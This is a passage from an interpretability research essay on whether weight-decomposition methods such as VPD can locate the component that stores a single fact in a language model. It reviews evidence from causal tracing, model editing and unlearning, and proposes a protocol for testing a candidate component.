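For one active circuit that is one neuron wide, this is √T/D, the same expression as for interference in the fact memory. It depends on the total number of circuits, including unused ones. The largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, so a one-layer memory probably understates how much an adversary could do in a real model. The ping-pong network avoids the problem because its unused circuits contribute nothing, but there is no evidence that language models store facts this way.

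Bushnaq and colleagues make the test less strict by requiring the adversary to share its masks across inputs. In the fact memory, an adversary that uses one mask for n subjects can raise each subject's wrong answer to a score of roughly 14.5/√n when n is large. This is 1.5 for 100 subjects, which is higher than the score for "golf", but 0.46 for 1,000 subjects and 0.15 for 10,000. Once more than about 200 subjects share a mask, the wrong answer on average scores below "golf", so the true components pass the test.

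Averaging the damage over a batch can hide a failure on a single fact. An adversary with a shared mask can target just 50 subjects in the batch, which raises each of their wrong answers to about 2. All 50 facts would then fail, but the average damage over tens of thousands of tokens would be tiny. Averaging protects true components from unfair attacks, but it could also hide an invented component that fails on only a few facts.

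Bushnaq and colleagues also propose requiring robustness only against ablations that people are likely to make, and tolerating failures on a few inputs. They accept that the unused circuits play some part in the computation, because their interference can matter in extremely rare cases. Leaving them out makes the description slightly less faithful but far shorter. They suggest that a future predictor could offer a range of cutoffs, letting researchers choose between a short description with only the most important subcomponents and a longer, more accurate one.

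This works well for someone who only wants to erase the golf fact, because they could test that edit directly, but less well for deciding whether the component is real, because that depends on combinations nobody would want to use in an edit.

VPD's adversary may also be too strict because it masks rank-one subcomponents separately, even if they belong to the same larger component. Suppose the Woods fact has a piece in each of two MLP layers, and on McIlroy's name one piece adds 0.5 to the score for golf while the other subtracts 0.5. Removing both pieces leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 0.5. Both pieces would therefore be counted as necessary for McIlroy, and the Woods fact would no longer look specific to Woods. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this happens. They suggest that future methods group the subcomponents during training, so that the adversary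 can mask each group as a unit.

A hand-built memory could help us judge how robust fact components should be. We know its true components, so we could run the same search on them, with the same sharing of masks, and record how much damage it does after 20, 80 or 320 steps. If a trained model's supposed fact components broke down much sooner than those of a similarly full hand-built memory, interference between stored facts would be a poor explanation.

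## What a fact component would show that activations do not

Suppose a decomposition avoids these errors and returns a component for the fact that Tiger Woods plays golf. Finding it would take far more computing than training a classifier to read the sport from an activation, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if the component tells us something that the classifier can't. The argument that it would has four premises:

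1. Activations show where an answer is present and whether the model uses it, but not which weights supply it.
2. A successful edit shows where one can override a fact, which may not be where the model stores it.
3. Removing a component only takes away weights that the model already has, so a researcher can't adjust the removal until the answer changes.
4. If the removal then has the predicted effects on prompts that played no part in finding the component, the component probably stores the fact.

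Experiments support the first two premises quite well. For stored facts, the other two are largely untested.

### Where the answer is present

An activation can contain an answer that the model never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, describes a model that receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats the numbers as unrelated, but anyone who studied its activations would find the curve and might conclude that the model had learned about it. Similarly, in Pythia, athletes' raw names already gave a classifier some clue to their sport before any MLP layer had looked anything up.

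A dictionary fitted to activations can also contain a latent that looks like a stored fact. The Apollo post describes a model that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four latents will still learn one latent per combination, because that way each object needs one active latent instead of two. If we replace the colours with Woods and Kobe Bryant, and the shapes with sport and birthplace, one of the four latents stands for Woods's sport. Training for sparsity is enough to produce this latent, regardless of how the weights store the fact.

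Changing an activation and watching the output is a better test of whether the model uses it, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that even a change with the intended effect can mislead. In an invented example, golfers have the activation (1, 0) and basketball players have (−1, 0). Later layers read only the second coordinate, which raises the score for "golf" but is 0 for every athlete. Swapping either coordinate alone between a golfer and a basketball player doesn't change the output. Replacing the basketball player's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the golfer's changes the activation to (0, 1), and the model now favours golf. The diagonal therefore passes the test, even though the model never normally gets the sport from it.

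Even a sound test of this kind leaves open which weights hold the fact. Suppose the model recalls Woods's sport with three pieces of its weights. A name piece recognises "Tiger Woods" and writes his key k. A storage piece reads k and writes a golf vector u. A relay piece reads u and raises the score of the word "golf". Causal tracing gives a positive result for all three, because restoring the activation after any of them brings the answer back. Removing the pieces one at a time would tell them apart:

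| Piece removed | Woods's sport | Rory McIlroy's sport | Woods's birthplace | Woods's sport, with u added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | lost | kept | lost | kept |
| Storage | lost | kept | kept | kept |
| Relay | lost | lost | kept | lost |

Ablating an activation direction can't produce the pattern for the storage piece. If we ablate k, the model loses Woods's birthplace as well as his sport, and if we ablate u, it loses the sport of every golfer. The fact is the link from k to u, which in this model exists only in the weights.

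Activations can still narrow the search. If a classifier can read "golf" after an MLP layer but not before it, that layer probably supplied the answer. Activations may also be enough for some purposes. For example, monitoring whether a model is processing something about golf doesn't require knowing which weights connect golf to Woods. Commenters on the Apollo post argued that knowing which concepts a model represents is valuable even if the model divides them up differently, and the Apollo researchers agreed that their examples don't prove that interpreting activations must fail.

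### Where one can override a fact

The main evidence for the second premise comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they expressed the result of causal tracing as a share of the probability lost to noise:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

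If a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it, and tracing found that place, the two numbers would rise together. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect:

| Used to predict ROME's success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
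| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every depth except the last layer, so tracing had little variation to explain, and the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing the correct answer and making it more likely. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, so tracing was of little use even for choosing where to erase a fact.

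Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They find this surprising because swapping layers around normally damages a transformer badly. They still accept that causal tracing shows where activations carry the answer, but they treat where an edit works best as a separate question.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) went further by optimising the edits. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard edit that pushes activations towards the truthful side worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

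The advantage nearly vanished when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads were then often as good as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could change every head. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched this result on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads kept only a slight lead on multiple-choice questions. This shows that a fair comparison must optimise the rival edits too. It doesn't show that a fact has no particular location, because truthfulness is a broad tendency.

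Controlled experiments on unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, had a similar result in 2025. Effective unlearning didn't depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

### What removing a component would add

To make a rank-one edit to W_out in GPT-2 small, we choose 3,840 numbers to produce the desired answer. With that much freedom, an edit can succeed even in a layer that contributes nothing to the fact. Once a decomposition is finished, we can remove one of its components without choosing any numbers. The result is also an ordinary set of weights for the original architecture, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, so we can run the altered model on any prompt without a replacement network.

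A direction from a sparse autoencoder could supply the read vector or the write vector of a rank-one change to the weights, but a researcher would still have to choose the other vector.

A component also lets us make predictions before we remove anything. If u vᵀ is a component of W_out and φ(x) is the vector of neuron values at some token, the component contributes

(v·φ(x)) u

to the layer's output there. We can calculate v·φ(x) for thousands of names and wordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 1 at "Tiger Woods", 0.9 at a misspelling of his name and 0.05 at "Rory McIlroy". Removing the component should then take away nearly as much of the golf signal for the misspelling, and very little for McIlroy. Later layers are nonlinear, so these predictions would be approximate, but a large loss for McIlroy would show that we had misunderstood the component.

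We could also test the component using VPD's importance predictor. Wherever the predictor gives the component an importance of zero, removing the component should hardly change the model's output. We could run the model on a million tokens of new text, with and without the component, and count how often this prediction fails. The failures would be especially informative because they would show the component affecting passages that nobody would have chosen as controls.

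### Three objections

One objection is that this evidence also comes from activations. VPD's predictor receives 27,648 activation values at each token and is trained on a chosen body of text to predict which subcomponents matter. The subcomponents are trained alongside it, so different text could split the same weights differently. The Apollo post reports that the features found by sparse autoencoders depend heavily on the dataset, and parameter decompositions could have the same weakness.

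The predictor only helps to find candidates, though. After training, we can discard it, subtract a component from the original weights and test the edited model on text from any source. This would show whether a given candidate works on other text, although the training text would still have influenced which candidates we found.

A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* made a more basic version of this objection, arguing that weights have no meaning apart from their inputs. The same weights could be safe when applied to one problem and unsafe on another. Likewise, a component that reads k is about Woods only because earlier layers turn his name into k, so even with a perfect decomposition, researchers would need activations to identify what its components are about.

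Another objection is that ablation is just one more intervention, and the altered model is one that training never produced. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ablations aren't truly causal, because the parts of a model interact. Removal can even erase a fact that a matrix doesn't contain. Any matrix W can be written as

W = u vᵀ + (W − u vᵀ)

where u is the golf vector and v is Woods's key. Suppose W stores nothing about golf and another layer supplies it. Removing the first term leaves a matrix that subtracts golf whenever Woods comes up, which could cancel the other layer's contribution. The model would forget his sport, and we might wrongly conclude that W had stored it.

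Masking should expose this error. The two terms cancel on Woods's key, so removing only the term in brackets would add a golf signal that the original model doesn't have. Both terms would therefore count as necessary. The projection that Christensen and Smith used on GPT-2 also gives some protection, because it removes only as much of the link from v to u as W contains, and does nothing if W has no such link.

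Ablating weights also avoids the need to choose a replacement value for an activation. Researchers who ablate activations can use zero, the average or the value on another prompt, and the results may differ. Bushnaq and colleagues instead remove one part of the sum that makes up the weights, but their results then depend on how the decomposition divided that sum.

The hardest objection concerns redundant copies, because a decomposition can mark one copy as essential and its backup as unneeded. Testing every pair of important subcomponents would be feasible, since VPD has about 205 at a typical token, which makes 20,910 pairs, but it would miss any backup with an importance of zero.

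We could instead remove the component and decompose the altered model again, using sentences about Woods. If the model now depends on a backup for the answer, the new decomposition should mark that backup as important. We could repeat this until the model stops outputting "golf", and count all the removed components as storing the fact. But each round would take a lot of compute, and the model would become less like the original with each removal. A component that fails a test of necessity may therefore still store the fact.

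### What edits to emoticons and German show

The closest evidence that subcomponents are good targets for editing comes from two experiments on the small language model decomposed with VPD. Both compared editing one subcomponent with training low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a model's existing weights.

In the first experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model write every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer's W_out that respond to the opening character of an emoticon but respond weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. Without further training, they replaced the write vector of one of these subcomponents with one that strongly promotes the token "o".

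The adapters changed the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on either 10 or 947 examples, each with 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's opening character, to predict "o" in the right place and leave other predictions alone. For a given probability of "o", they then compared the side effects on nearby tokens and across the whole dataset:

| Adapter trained on | Side effects nearby | Side effects across the dataset |
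|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | fewer than the manual edit | more than the manual edit |
| 947 examples | fewer than the manual edit | fewer than the manual edit |

The manual edit therefore did better only on the broader measure, and only against adapters with very little training data. Parts of the comparison's design also favoured the manual edit. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. They also used the chosen subcomponent's importance to decide which tokens should change. If that subcomponent missed a real emoticon, an adapter that correctly changed it would have scored worse on side effects.

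The edit doesn't concern a fact, since an opening colon has no single correct continuation for the model to memorise. It also tests only the subcomponent's read vector, because Bushnaq and colleagues supplied a new write vector. The result shows that the read vector picks out emoticons fairly well, but not what the original subcomponent contributed.

The German edit, from August 2026, changed only the multiplier on one subcomponent. Training it took about four German tokens, while adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens for a comparable result. The experimenter calls this cheating in a sense, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text.

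The edits also differed in how they generalised beyond German and English, the only languages the training objective covered. With 2,048 German tokens, the adapters often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well, while the edit to one subcomponent damaged only Italian. An adapter confined to the same matrix as the subcomponent still damaged all three, so the subcomponent's advantage did not come just from choosing the right matrix. The GPT-2 test on two sports lacked this kind of control.

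The edit is still weak evidence about storage, because it reversed the subcomponent instead of removing it. A very large positive multiplier also brought performance on German close to random guessing, though with more damage elsewhere. If reversing and amplifying a part both destroy an ability, the damage alone doesn't show what the part normally does. Knowing German also involves far more than a single fact.

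### A protocol for one fact

A convincing test would fix the component first and then try it on prompts and models that played no part in finding it. These are the results to expect if a component stores only the fact that Woods plays golf:

| Test | Expected result | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | "Golf" becomes much less likely | The component serves one phrase |
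| Other facts about Woods | No change | It serves the person or the name |
| Reversed questions | No change | It serves golf in general |
| Questions that use his sport as a step | The model fails | The model has another copy or route |
| Other edits of equal size | More side effects for the same loss | Many changes at "Woods" would do |
| New training runs | Removal has the same effects | The split is partly arbitrary |
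| Further training on other athletes | "Golf" does not return | The edit hid the fact |
| A planted fact | The method finds it | The method misses or distorts facts |

At least one reversed question should include Woods's name, such as "Of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods, the golfer is". The reversed question in the GPT-2 test did not. If the model still picks Woods after the removal, it may have a separate link from golf to Woods, or it may be using other stored information about the two men.

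Multi-step questions can test whether the model uses the component when the fact is an intermediate step, and whether it stores another copy of the fact in a later layer. To complete "The sport that Tiger Woods plays uses a ball and a", the model can look up his sport first and then the equipment. Removing the component should make this harder. For "The most famous athlete from Cypress, California, plays the sport of", the model must first identify the athlete as Woods. If the component is in an early layer, the model may identify him too late to use it, so a correct answer could come from another copy of the fact in a later layer.

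A model might also infer that Woods plays golf from other knowledge, such as the tournaments he has won. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that language models can often recover an unlearned fact in this way. To prevent this, the paper maps the supporting facts as a network and unlearns a set that cuts every route to the target fact. Making a model forget requires blocking these routes, but a test of what one component stores should leave them in place and measure the model's immediate answer, before it reasons in writing.

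We should also check whether the altered model's activations still carry the fact. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that a linear readout can still recover supposedly forgotten data from a model's activations. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data. For Woods, a classifier trained on other athletes could test whether his activations still indicate golf. The test would need a comparison with names the model doesn't know, since a name alone gives some clue to the sport.

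Unlearning research gives some reason to check the weights too. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found that existing methods barely change the weight vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* also reports that editing features in the weights removes concepts more precisely and reliably. Both studies concern whole concepts, each involving many facts.

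Further training can reveal a fact that an edit has only hidden. After removing the component, we could train the model on the sports of other athletes, without mentioning Woods. If "golf" came back for Woods, the removal probably left the link in place. We could then train the model on the Woods fact itself and compare how many examples it needs with how many it needs to learn an invented athlete's sport. If it relearned Woods's sport much faster, some trace of the fact probably survived, although a familiar name may be easier to learn about anyway.

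Each edit compared with removing the component should change the layer's output at "Woods" by the same amount as the removal does. One set of edits could combine the component's read vector with random write vectors. Another could use the matrix's singular vectors that are most active at "Woods". Christensen and Smith compared SPD with singular vectors, but only on their toy transformer, where SPD matched the model's output with fewer pieces. If removing the component caused fewer side effects than all of 99 edits with random write vectors, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1%.

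Wang and Veitch's work suggests that comparing the component with random alternatives isn't enough. We should also train rank-one edits in several layers to erase "golf" on one set of wordings, then test them on new ones. An optimised edit might erase the fact as cleanly as removing the component does. In that case, clean erasure would be poor evidence of where the model stores the fact, and support for the component would have to come from its predictions and the planted-fact test.

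Repeating the decomposition with new random starting points takes a lot of compute but is necessary. When Bushnaq and colleagues grouped VPD's subcomponents into larger components, the average best match between runs rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. A network may have many equally good decompositions, so it would be better to compare the effects of removing each run's golf component from the same model. If two components have different directions but affect the same prompts in the same way, they may be different descriptions of one mechanism. If they affect different prompts, at least one of them isn't specific to the fact.

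Planting a fact would let us check a decomposition against a known answer, which we don't have for real facts. We could invent an athlete, add a known rank-one matrix P to one layer so that the model names a sport for that athlete, and then decompose the new weights without using P. We would also know how the model should respond to every prompt after the fact is removed, because it should respond as it did before we added P. Friedman and Song did a similar experiment with edited facts, but they looked for the changes with a transcoder trained before the edit.

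The recovered matrix would have to match P closely. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosine similarities of their read vectors and of their write vectors. If both are 0.9, the matrices have a similarity of 0.81, and the recovered matrix, even when scaled to fit P best, misses 1 − 0.81², or 34%, of P's squared size. Planting hundreds of facts at once would also show how the method handles interference.

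One added matrix may still be easier to find than a fact that training has spread over several layers. It would be more realistic to teach the invented fact by ordinary fine-tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which could help identify what changed. We would then know when the fact entered the weights, but not exactly which matrix to look for.

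Researchers should also run the same sentences about the invented athlete through a decomposition of the original model, which never learned the fact. If that decomposition returns an equally convincing component for the athlete's sport, the method produces components for facts the model doesn't store.
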